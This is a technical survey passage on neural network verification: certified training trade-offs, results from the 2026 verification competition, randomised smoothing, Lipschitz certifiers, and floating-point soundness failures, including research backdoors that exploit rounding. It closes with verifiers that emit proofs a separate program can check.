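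De Palma and colleagues set α to 0.004 on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, 0.01 on TinyImageNet, and 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Raising α steadily lowers ordinary accuracy, but certified accuracy can rise before it falls, so the best value depends on the radius and on the verifier that will check the network.

The researchers estimated the true worst loss with branch and bound, and found that the α that brought the combined loss closest to it did not always give the best network. The attack is still essential at small radii. When they replaced the attacked image with the original at 2/255, certified accuracy fell from 63.2% to 36.1%, even though they had raised α to compensate.

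Published comparisons between such methods are less reliable than they look. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that researchers usually report one setting per method, although every method can give up some accuracy to gain more certificates. They tried 300 settings for each method on each task and compared the best trade-offs. Older methods did much better than their published results, and at radius 8/255 plain IBP was still among the best when accuracy mattered most. They conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

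They also found that the common practice of tuning on the test images inflates the scores. When they tuned on separate images instead, the trade-offs on CIFAR-10 were worse for every method.

### How much search adds

De Palma and colleagues verified their MTL-IBP networks in three ways. The table gives the certified accuracy with each.

| Images and radius | IBP alone | Better of IBP and CROWN | Branch and bound |
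|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 1.41% | 10.87% | 12.13% |

Full search added 11.9 percentage points in the first row and between 0.8 and 2.4 in the others. Splitting accounts for only part of these gains, because the full verifier also optimised the slopes of its relaxations. The verifier could run for up to half an hour per image.

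Search also allows developers to train with a much smaller α. In the first row, IBP alone certifies no images, even though its bounds were part of the training loss. The network needs a stronger verifier to be certified, but it reaches 80.1% accuracy. The best published network trained with plain IBP reached 68.1% accuracy and 56.2% certified accuracy, although it was twice as wide.

### The competition benchmark

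Konstantin Kaulen built a benchmark for the 2026 competition from six MTL-IBP networks. Ladner and colleagues report each network's results on 10,000 test images, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
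| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Because of the timeouts, we can't tell which of the first two networks is more robust. If every undecided image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. If none were, the standard network would be ahead by almost six percentage points.

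Kaulen then sorted the images by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. For each network he drew two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. The 60 instances therefore include 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in its standard configuration.

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
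| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 55.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 33.3% |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 26.7% |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 18.3% |

These rates come from a deliberately difficult sample. Across all 60,000 images, α,β-CROWN had reached an answer for 95%. The competition also allowed an average of only six minutes per instance.

SuperSimple, which never splits, found as many counterexamples as the two leaders but no proofs. It ran without a graphics processor, and α,β-CROWN had solved at most 12 of the 60 instances within 10 seconds. SuperSimple's lack of proofs is therefore compatible with the much higher certified accuracy that relaxation alone achieved in De Palma and colleagues' tests.

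### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no case-splitting, because it treats the network as a black box. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the most common label. This vote defines a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier.

Suppose the winning label has a probability of at least p, where p is above 1/2, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Moving the image by a Euclidean distance r shifts the noise by the same distance. This can lower the label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) at worst, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The vote therefore cannot change as long as:

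r < σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58.

The method can handle any network that a developer has the computing power to run many times, including full-sized ImageNet classifiers. However, it has to estimate p from a sample, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label and the permitted chance of error is 0.1%, one can conclude that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. More noise increases the radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

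The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier's vote, not the original network's own predictions. Using the smoothed classifier requires running the network many times for every prediction.

Euclidean radii are not directly comparable with the pixel limits in the tables above. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 2/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.43, and changing them by 8/255 moves it 1.74. A Euclidean certificate must have at least the corresponding radius to cover every change a pixel limit allows.

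### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound L limits how quickly an output can change: if the input moves a distance d, the output changes by at most Ld. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, calculate such a bound for the margin between each pair of labels:

1. For every layer except the last, find an upper limit on how much its weight matrix can stretch any vector. ReLUs never increase the distance between two vectors, so they need no correction.
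2. Multiply these limits together.
3. Subtract one label's row of weights in the last layer from the other's, and multiply the product by the length of the difference.

The program does this once per network. It then certifies an output at radius ε if the top score exceeds each rival's by more than εL. If L is 3 and the smallest lead is 1.2, for example, every radius below 0.4 is safe. Each certificate takes one run of the network and a few multiplications, and it is deterministic. (Tobler and colleagues also proved their program correct, after finding errors in an earlier certifier, some due to floating-point arithmetic.)

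The product can be much too large, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as possible. In the network used as an example for α,β-CROWN, f = ReLU(x₁ − 7x₂ + 6) − ReLU(5x₁ − x₂ − 7), the first layer stretches vectors by up to 7.4 and the output weights have length 1.4. The bound is therefore 10.5, but the steepest slope of f is 7.2. The gap can grow with every layer, so the method works best on networks whose training kept the bounds small.

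Most Lipschitz certificates concern Euclidean distance, but some architectures provide them for the maximum norm. In such a network, no score changes by more than the largest pixel change, so a prediction is certified if its score leads every other by more than 2ε. De Palma names SortNet as the best of these networks. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet has 54.8% accuracy and 40.4% certified accuracy, while De Palma's 2026 networks average 55.2% and 35.1%. At 2/255, SortNet is far behind in both accuracy (67.7% against 81.6%) and certified accuracy (56.9% against 64.4%). De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius.

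### Designed for verification, or verified as trained

Kaulen and colleagues want certified training to aim for fast verification instead of gaining a few more proofs from longer time limits. When they cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the best trade-offs stayed the same, and the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208. The strongest evidence for designing networks this way is that adversarially trained networks get almost no certificates on CIFAR-10. The gap of more than 60 points at 2/255 is far larger than anything better search has gained on certifiable networks.

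The opposing view is that a useful verifier must handle networks as people train them in practice. The competition's VGG-16 benchmark follows this approach. Stanley Bak proposed it to extend verification to a well-studied ImageNet architecture. A developer who already has an accurate network wants a guarantee for that network, and retraining produces a different one. At 8/255, certified training would also lower accuracy by 23 percentage points, leaving a CIFAR-10 classifier that misclassifies almost half of its images. For most applications, certificates on about a third of the images don't justify that loss.

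Developers may not have to choose between accuracy and certifiability when the network has few inputs, as the aircraft networks do. For image classifiers, the case for certified training is strongest at small radii. On TinyImageNet at a radius of 1/255, certified training lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and nearly doubled the share of certified images.

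## Verifiers that certified false properties

An UNSAT answer should mean that no counterexample exists, but several leading verifiers have certified images on a network that misclassifies almost every image when it runs in a different number format. Verifiers also gave wrong answers in both the 2025 and 2026 competitions.

A verifier can certify a false property for three reasons. Rounding errors in its own arithmetic may cause it to rule out a subproblem that contains a counterexample. Its proof may be correct for the network as a mathematical function, while the machine that runs the network computes slightly different values. Or the verifier may contain a programming error.

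### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a computer rounds every number to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and −1,000. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, and then subtracts 1,000 to get 0. Adding 1,000 and −1,000 first gives the correct answer, 4.

The same happens in binary. In the 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers are 2 apart from 2⁵³ upwards (about nine quadrillion), so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³:

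(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

32-bit floating point cannot represent every integer above 2²⁴, about 17 million, and it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 down to 2²⁴. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, taken from left to right, is therefore 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

A neuron may add up thousands of terms. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity explain in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

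### Rounding inside the verifier

Reluplex monitored its accumulated rounding error, which reduced the risk of a false proof but did not remove it. Jia and Rinard (2020) later showed that an attacker can exploit rounding. They found images that a network misclassified even though a complete verifier had certified the region around them. Their attack works only if the verifier and the running network use different precision.

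In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor, a hidden part that changes the network's answers. They designed the networks so that numerical errors in the verifier's integer-programming solver would make it miss the backdoor. When Szász and colleagues later tested other verifiers on one of these networks, only those that use an optimisation solver failed.

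Outward rounding can keep bound propagation sound despite floating-point error. When a bound has no exact floating-point form, the verifier rounds a lower bound down and an upper bound up. The resulting interval may be slightly too wide, but it always contains the exact value.

### Networks that behave differently once deployed

Outward rounding keeps a proof about the exact value sound, but a deployed network does not compute the exact value. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish the theoretical network f(x), which uses real numbers, from the deployed network r(x; E). The environment E includes the number format, hardware, software and order of operations. If the order can vary, r(x; E) is the set of all outputs the machine might produce for x.

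A verifier is called theoretically sound if its UNSAT answers are true of f. It is called practically sound if those answers are true of every output in r(x; E), for every machine-representable input x in the region.

Szász and colleagues proved that when a verifier adds constants using intervals with outward rounding, the resulting interval always contains the exact sum. But if the environment allows every order of addition, then for some constants the interval misses a result that the machine can produce. Sorting the constants by size first doesn't solve this. A verifier could get a safe lower bound by adding in the order that gives the smallest result, but the researchers suspect that finding this order is NP-hard. CROWN and zonotope methods have the same weakness, because for a sum of constants they reduce to much the same interval calculation.

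#### A backdoor that depends on the machine

To demonstrate the problem, the researchers put detector neurons into a classifier for handwritten digits. Their hardest detector computes this sum, with 512 ones:

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³

Adding the terms from left to right is exact at every step and gives 512. If 2⁵³ comes first, rounding removes each 1 in turn and the result is 0. The network classifies normally when the detector gives 512, but a result of 0 activates a backdoor that changes the labels. Interval arithmetic from left to right gives 512 for both bounds, so the verifier does not detect the backdoor.

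The modified classifiers are 98.11% accurate in normal operation and 0.11% accurate when the backdoor is active. The researchers ran the networks with order detectors in eight environments, each combining one of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. Since every network can be executed in a way that misclassifies almost every image, they counted a verifier as successful only if it certified no images.

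| Detector | Environments that activated the backdoor | Successful configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | every run in the targeted format | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easy | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, medium | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hard | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The network with the easy order detector misclassified almost every image when PyTorch ran it on a GPU one image at a time, but it worked normally in batches of ten. When Flux ran it on a CPU, it worked normally on single images and misclassified almost every image in batches of ten.

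The verifiers included MIPVerify, which uses integer programming, and MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. The four that handled the medium detector were DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono. DeepPoly uses linear bounds similar to CROWN's, DeepZ uses zonotopes, and the other two add integer programming to these methods. Szász and colleagues attribute these successes to luck. The verifiers may have used wider intervals or happened to add the terms in a different order.

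Most of the certificates can be true of the network in exact arithmetic, where the medium detector's sum is 2 and the hard one's is 512, both of which mean normal behaviour. These failures therefore do not show that a verifier miscalculated, and repeating the verification in exact arithmetic would give the same answer. The exception is β-CROWN in 32-bit mode. Its test network had a backdoor for 64-bit machines, where the detector gives 1. The exact sum is also 1, so these certificates were apparently false even in exact arithmetic, which suggests that the verifier's own rounding made it miss the backdoor.

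The hard detector never activated its backdoor in the eight environments. The researchers argue that a verifier should catch the backdoor anyway, because users can rarely list every order of operations a complex system might use. If the environment is deterministic and fully known, a verifier can follow the same operations in the same order and format, which makes interval bounds practically sound. Fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, is another option.

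### Programming errors in a certifier

A certifier by Leino and colleagues bounds how quickly a network's scores can change. Tobler and colleagues later found three faults in it, two of which were ordinary bugs.

One flaw affected networks with small weights. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, halving all the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next leaves its outputs unchanged. Tobler and colleagues did this repeatedly to an ordinary digit classifier, until the certifier calculated far too small a bound on how fast the network's outputs could change. The certifier then reported that the network classified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly and robustly at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

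The second bug made the program certify as robust any input for which the network's output scores are all equal. These inputs lie on a decision boundary and are not robust at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input by gradient descent.

The third fault came from rounding. If the weights are tiny enough, the computed rate of change becomes 0, and the certifier certifies that the output never changes. Tobler and colleagues' own certifier uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof that its code is correct, which rules out all three faults. It still assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic.

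### Certifiers that allow for rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines how much this remaining assumption matters. A Lipschitz-based certifier deliberately overestimates how fast the scores can change, so its safety margin might have been large enough to cover the rounding errors.

Murray found counterexamples to the formally verified certifier in 32-bit arithmetic on all three of its original image classifiers. But the radii were tiny, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and Murray had moved the starting images close to a decision boundary. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

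Murray then searched for counterexamples around unmodified test images at the standard radii, first on the original networks and then on networks with altered weights. The altered digit network adds one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so rounding distorts the much smaller values that carry the information.

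| Images | Euclidean radius | False certificates found, original network | False certificates found, altered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The percentages are shares of the certified images. The altered digit network has 98.33% accuracy, compared with 98.40% for the original, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the change. The counts are minimums because the attack can miss counterexamples.

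Murray's new certifier requires the winning score to have a larger lead, adding a bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius. The proofs also exclude overflow, where a number becomes too large for its format.

An allowance of this kind can also deal with an unknown order of addition. For a sum of n numbers, a standard bound on the rounding error, in any order, is approximately:

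(n − 1) × u × (sum of the absolute values)

Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, 2⁻⁵³ in the 64-bit format. For the hard detector, n is 514 and the absolute values add up to about 2⁵⁴, so the bound allows an error of about 1,026. The exact result is 512, so a verifier using this bound could not rule out 0. Finding the worst order of addition may be NP-hard, but a bound that covers all orders is easy to compute. It produces more false alarms.

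Murray's certifier takes milliseconds per input on a CPU, and one test covered all 500,000 test inputs of HIGGS, a tabular data set. Allowing for rounding reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss. The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the program is unverified Python.

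The comparison with ERAN, the toolkit that contains DeepPoly and DeepZ, shows that the allowance for rounding error can greatly reduce how much other methods certify. In 32-bit arithmetic, ERAN's GPU version certified almost nothing on four of five image networks. Even when Murray reduced ERAN's allowance below what soundness requires, ERAN lost most of its certificates on three of them. Neither program uses case-splitting to recover certificates, so the results do not show how rounding-aware branch and bound would perform on the large image networks in the competition.

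### SoundnessBench and the disputed counterexamples

The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, which, like SAT ReLU, tests verifiers on queries with known answers. All 50 of its instances in the 2025 competition had a counterexample, and some of the counterexamples were hidden where standard gradient attacks have trouble finding them.

α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 but answered UNSAT on another 12. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, answered UNSAT on 18 and found none. Kaulen and colleagues state that an UNSAT answer on this benchmark probably indicates a bug.

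Even so, the competition's main scoring gave NeuralSAT and CORA full points for these 30 answers. The organisers penalise an UNSAT answer only if another verifier submits a valid counterexample, and they check each counterexample by running the network on their own machine. Under the strict rule, the output on that machine had to violate the property with no numerical tolerance. Suppose a property fails when y is 0 or less. A verifier might find an input where its GPU computes y = −0.0000001, while the organisers' machine computes +0.0000001. The strict check then rejects the counterexample, and the false UNSAT answer is not penalised.

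Kaulen and colleagues found during the evaluation that this happens when the same counterexample runs on different hardware, so they published a second set of scores that allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, wrong answers rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. Under the original strict scoring, α,β-CROWN also got credit for all 50 counterexamples, so opposite answers to the same query both earned points.

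The tolerance can also be unfair to a verifier whose proof is correct. If the true minimum of y is 0.0000005, the property holds, but the point where y reaches that minimum counts as a counterexample under the tolerance, so the verifier is penalised for proving the property. PyRAT, whose developers describe it as sound under floating-point arithmetic, had no wrong answers under the strict rule and two with the tolerance. The totals are not enough to determine whether those two proofs were false.

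The 2026 rule replaced both versions. According to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample's input must now lie inside the specified region, with no tolerance. The organisers then compute the output in a fixed software environment on a CPU. The counterexample earns full points if this output violates the property or comes within 10⁻⁴ of doing so, but it overturns UNSAT answers only if the violation is exact.

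This protects correct proofs and does not penalize a verifier for small differences between machines. However, two contradictory answers can still both earn points near the boundary. A fixed environment makes the decision repeatable, but does not determine whether the property holds in real arithmetic.

### Wrong answers in 2026

The official count combines false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, even though a false proof is much harder to detect than an invalid counterexample.

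| Verifier | Wrong answers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on SafeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on SafeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on SafeNLP, 4 on three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted digit images, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

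The report gives a cause only for Agate, an early-stage verifier by David Shriver. A last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid. Agate received credit for none of its counterexamples, which fits this explanation.

Most of NeuralSAT's and nnenum's wrong answers on the small text classifiers in SafeNLP were probably also rejected counterexamples. The benchmark has 662 instances with a known counterexample, and NeuralSAT received credit for 573. The remaining 89 nearly match its 86 penalties. False UNSAT answers would produce the same totals, but neither verifier had a penalty on SafeNLP under the strict rule in 2025, and the two competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code. The rule change is therefore a more likely cause than a new bug.

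Rounding could easily push a counterexample out of the permitted region. Many counterexamples lie in a corner of the input box, with every input at one of its limits. If an upper limit is 0.1, the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.1000000015, slightly too large. With 30 inputs, the point falls outside the region if any one of them is rounded past its limit.

These penalties probably decided third place. NeuralSAT finished 88 points behind PyRAT, and it would have scored 89 points more if it had left the 86 instances unanswered.

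NeuralSAT's eight errors on SoundnessBench are more worrying, since its 12 UNSAT answers there in 2025 were false. The 2026 version has 60 instances, and five verifiers each received credit for 14 proofs, so it apparently includes some true properties. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 and got one wrong, even though its team had proposed the benchmark.

PyRAT, Vibecheck, Bright, NNV and n2v (a Python successor to NNV) had no recorded wrong answers. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because some false proofs may have gone undetected. PyRAT's developers now claim floating-point soundness only on CPUs, and in 2026 PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU.

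Another way to check for errors, used by ACT's developers, is to run the network on sample inputs and test whether the values at each stage lie within the bounds the verifier calculated. A value outside its bounds reveals a fault even if the final answer is right. The check can only find errors that affect the sampled inputs, and ACT still gave ten wrong answers.

### UNSAT answers based on samples

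Some programs in the competition return UNSAT without a proof. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, runs the network on evenly spread sample points, then uses optimisation to search near those points for higher and lower outputs. If none of the outputs it finds violates the property, it can answer UNSAT.

SobolBox finds a range that lies inside the network's true range of outputs, while a linear relaxation gives a range that contains the true one. SobolBox can therefore miss a violation that lies just outside the range it finds. Das describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

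In 2025, SobolBox received credit for 795 UNSAT answers on SafeNLP under the strict rule. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances, proving 433 and reporting counterexamples for the other 647. If those counterexamples were real, at least 362 of SobolBox's credited answers were false. Applying the tolerance of 10⁻⁶ raised the number of SobolBox answers counted as wrong across all benchmarks from 55 to 437.

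NNV normally computes sets that contain all possible outputs, but it also has a mode based on conformal prediction. This mode uses a sample of outputs to calculate a range that should contain the output for a new random input with a chosen probability. It can handle larger networks than NNV's exact analysis can. n2v offers a similar mode.

A guarantee based on random sampling provides little assurance about rare inputs. If counterexamples fill one millionth of a region, 10,000 random samples miss all of them 99% of the time. An attacker needs only one counterexample and does not search for it at random.

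In 2025 NNV answered UNSAT on 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and took first place on that benchmark under the strict rule. α,β-CROWN proved 100 instances and found counterexamples to 29. Even if NNV's ten unanswered instances were all among those 29, its answers contradicted at least 19 counterexamples. The tolerant scoring penalised 19 of its answers and reduced its score to 0. NNV's statistical mode probably produced these answers, but the competition report does not list the mode used on each benchmark.

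A probability estimate can be useful if nobody is trying to make the network fail. But the competition gives it the same points as a proof, so counts of "verified" instances can include both.

### Ordinary networks and hostile ones

Rounding is unlikely to invalidate many certificates for a developer who trains and verifies a network in good faith. Murray found no false certificates for ordinary test images at the standard radii, though that certifier had a safety margin, which a complete verifier lacks. A developer who uses a complete verifier to find the largest safe radius will end up very close to a counterexample, where a small rounding error can change the answer. Szász and colleagues also cite Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025), who produced adversarial inputs by changing only the order of operations.

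Such a developer can have the verifier prove, for example, that the correct label leads by at least 0.001 instead of by any positive amount. This margin allows for small differences between machines and small rounding errors inside the verifier. It does not protect against a bug like the one that made Leino and colleagues' certifier underestimate the rate of change.

A network supplier who benefits from a false certificate can choose weights that amplify rounding errors or hide a backdoor, while accuracy on test images stays normal. A fixed margin of 0.001 does not help, because the backdoor changes the scores by far more than that. The supplier needs to know something about the machine that will run the network, but guessing that it uses 32-bit numbers is often enough.

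A buyer in this position should verify the network for the number format and software used in deployment, or use a certifier that accounts for rounding. Having a separate program check the verifier's proof in exact arithmetic would expose bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but not a backdoor that exists only in the deployed network.

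## Proofs that a separate program can check

One run of the network is enough to check a SAT answer, but most verifiers give no evidence for an UNSAT answer. The user has to trust the whole verifier, which for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT is about 20,000 lines of code, according to *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025). Many SAT and SMT solvers produce a proof that a much smaller program can check. A few neural network verifiers can now do the same, but only for fairly small networks.

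### Splits and multipliers

The proof has the same shape as the search tree. Each inner node records a split, and each leaf holds evidence that its subproblem contains no counterexample. The checker confirms that every split covers both phases, so that no input is left out, and then checks the evidence at each leaf.

At a leaf, the verifier has a list of linear constraints with no solution. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that one can multiply some of these constraints by suitable numbers and add them to get an obviously false statement, such as 2.5 ≤ 2. The verifier only has to store the multipliers for that leaf. Finding them requires solving a linear program, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

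The two-neuron network from the first section has z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. To prove that y stays below 2.5, assume that y is at least 2.5 and derive a contradiction in each of the three leaves:

| Leaf | Output | Multipliers for the input limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ inactive | y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | ½ for x₁ ≤ 1, ½ for −x₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
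| z₁ active, z₂ inactive | y = x₁ + x₂ | 1 for x₁ ≤ 1, 1 for x₂ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| z₁ active, z₂ active | y = 2x₁ | 2 for x₁ ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

The network's own equations need multipliers too. In the last leaf they are:

x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0, x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0, z₁ − a₁ = 0, z₂ − a₂ = 0, a₁ + a₂ − y = 0

If every multiplier is 1, the sum is 2x₁ − y = 0. But x₁ is at most 1 and y is at least 2.5, so 2x₁ − y is at most −0.5 and can't be 0.

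Marabou's proofs store the multipliers for the equations, and the checker works out which limits to use. In general, let the equations be Ax = 0, with limits lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ, and let w be the list of multipliers. Adding up the multiplied equations gives c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ = 0. The leaf is closed if the largest possible value of the left-hand side is negative:

(sum of cⱼuⱼ over positive cⱼ) + (sum of cⱼlⱼ over negative cⱼ) < 0

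The first leaf needs an extra step because neuron 2 is still unsplit there. The leaf's bound comes from the triangle relaxation, which is valid only if z₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the proof must also establish that range. Marabou's proofs use lemmas about single bounds instead of the triangle relaxation. Here, adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1 proves that z₂ ≤ 2, and a rule about ReLUs then gives a₂ ≤ 2. Since a₁ is 0 in this leaf, y is again at most 2. Each lemma has its own multipliers, which the checker must also verify.

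### The first proofs from Marabou

Simplex produces the multipliers almost as a by-product, because every row of its tableau is a sum of multiples of the original equations. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of Marabou that stores the multipliers behind every bound it tightens. When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, subtracting one bound's multipliers from the other's gives the evidence that the leaf has no solution.

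On the aircraft networks, producing proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it. But *Marabou 2.0* notes that proof production works with only some of the verifier's features, so users who want a proof have to give up the others.

### Shorter proofs

Marabou stores every lemma as soon as it derives it, even if the proof never uses it. On the aircraft networks, the average proof contained 302,021 lists of multipliers, one for each leaf or lemma. With 16 gigabytes of memory, 57 of 180 queries ran out of space. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove the unused lemmas during the search.

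The method starts from a closed leaf and works backwards, marking the lemmas that supplied its bounds, then the lemmas behind those, and deletes the rest. A further step removes marked lemmas if the contradiction has enough margin to hold without them. In the last leaf above, the maximum of 2x₁ − y is −0.5. Suppose a lemma had tightened the upper limit on x₁ from 1.2 to 1. With the original limit, the maximum would be −0.1, which is still negative, so the contradiction holds without the lemma.

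| Networks | Lists of multipliers, before and after | Checking time (s) | Verification time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021; 52,890 | 66.4; 7.8 | 266; 295 |
| Control certificates (Cersyve) | 163,592; 51,284 | 13.8; 2.6 | 87; 93 |
| Digit classifier | 49,202; 8,820 | 1,633; 266 | 1,278; 1,583 |
| Wine classifier | 55,343; 34,852 | 2.7; 1.9 | 61; 60 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550; 8,017 | 0.3; 0.1 | 0.6; 0.6 |
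| Text classifiers (SafeNLP) | 55,067; 10,119 | 5.9; 1.0 | 14.7; 14.9 |

These averages cover only queries that every version solved. Tracing the lemmas accounts for most of the reduction. On the aircraft networks, tracing alone prevented all memory failures and raised the number of proofs from 82 to 107. Before minimisation, checking the digit classifier's proofs took longer than verification.

### PICID and a standard proof format

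Marabou's original proofs have their own format, so only checkers written for Marabou can read them. PICID combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL and learns clauses from failed branches. It writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, using the Boolean steps from CaDiCaL and the multipliers from Marabou. Carcara, an existing Alethe checker, can check the whole proof in exact arithmetic.

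Isac and colleagues tested PICID on 16 processor cores, with a limit of 30 or 90 minutes per query:

| Networks | Most neurons | UNSAT answers | Valid proofs | Proofs with gaps | Invalid proofs | Checking unfinished | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Cersyve | 198 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | 128 | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| Digit classifiers | 1,024 | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

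The reported rate of more than 99% valid proofs matches the 527 valid proofs among the 532 that Carcara finished checking. But PICID gave 598 UNSAT answers, so only 88% of those answers had a complete, checked proof. The 54 answers without a proof came from preprocessing (the simplification before the search), which PICID's proofs do not cover.

A gap marks a leaf whose multipliers failed a test inside PICID, usually because of rounding. On one Cersyve query, PICID returned UNSAT although Marabou had found a counterexample. The proof had gaps at the leaves where the error could have occurred. Carcara rejected two other Cersyve proofs outright.

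PICID is slow compared with verifiers that produce no proofs. On the aircraft networks, it took an average of 618 seconds to reach an UNSAT answer, and Carcara took another 1,014 seconds to check the proof. On almost the same queries in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 139 properties with a limit of 116 seconds each. On SafeNLP, α,β-CROWN proved 418 properties and PICID proved 263, even though the competition allowed only about 20 seconds per query on average. General-purpose SMT solvers do far worse than PICID. One of them, cvc5, can also produce proofs, but it solved none of the aircraft queries within two hours.

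### Proofs that store only the splits

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer wanted a format that the fastest verifiers could use. Their activation pattern tree proofs (APTP) record which phases lead to each leaf and leave out the multipliers. For the two-neuron network, the main part of the proof would be three lines:

- z₁ < 0
- z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0
- z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0

The verifier can use any bounding method, because it doesn't have to record why a leaf is closed. The researchers adapted α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to write these proofs. Their checker, about 800 lines of Python, rebuilds each leaf and uses Gurobi to confirm that it has no solution.

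The new checker was tested on 400 true robustness properties of 16 networks with up to 3,920 neurons, with a limit of 1,000 seconds to find and check each proof. NeuralSAT with the new checker completed 363, while Marabou with its own checker completed 70, only one of them on a convolutional network.

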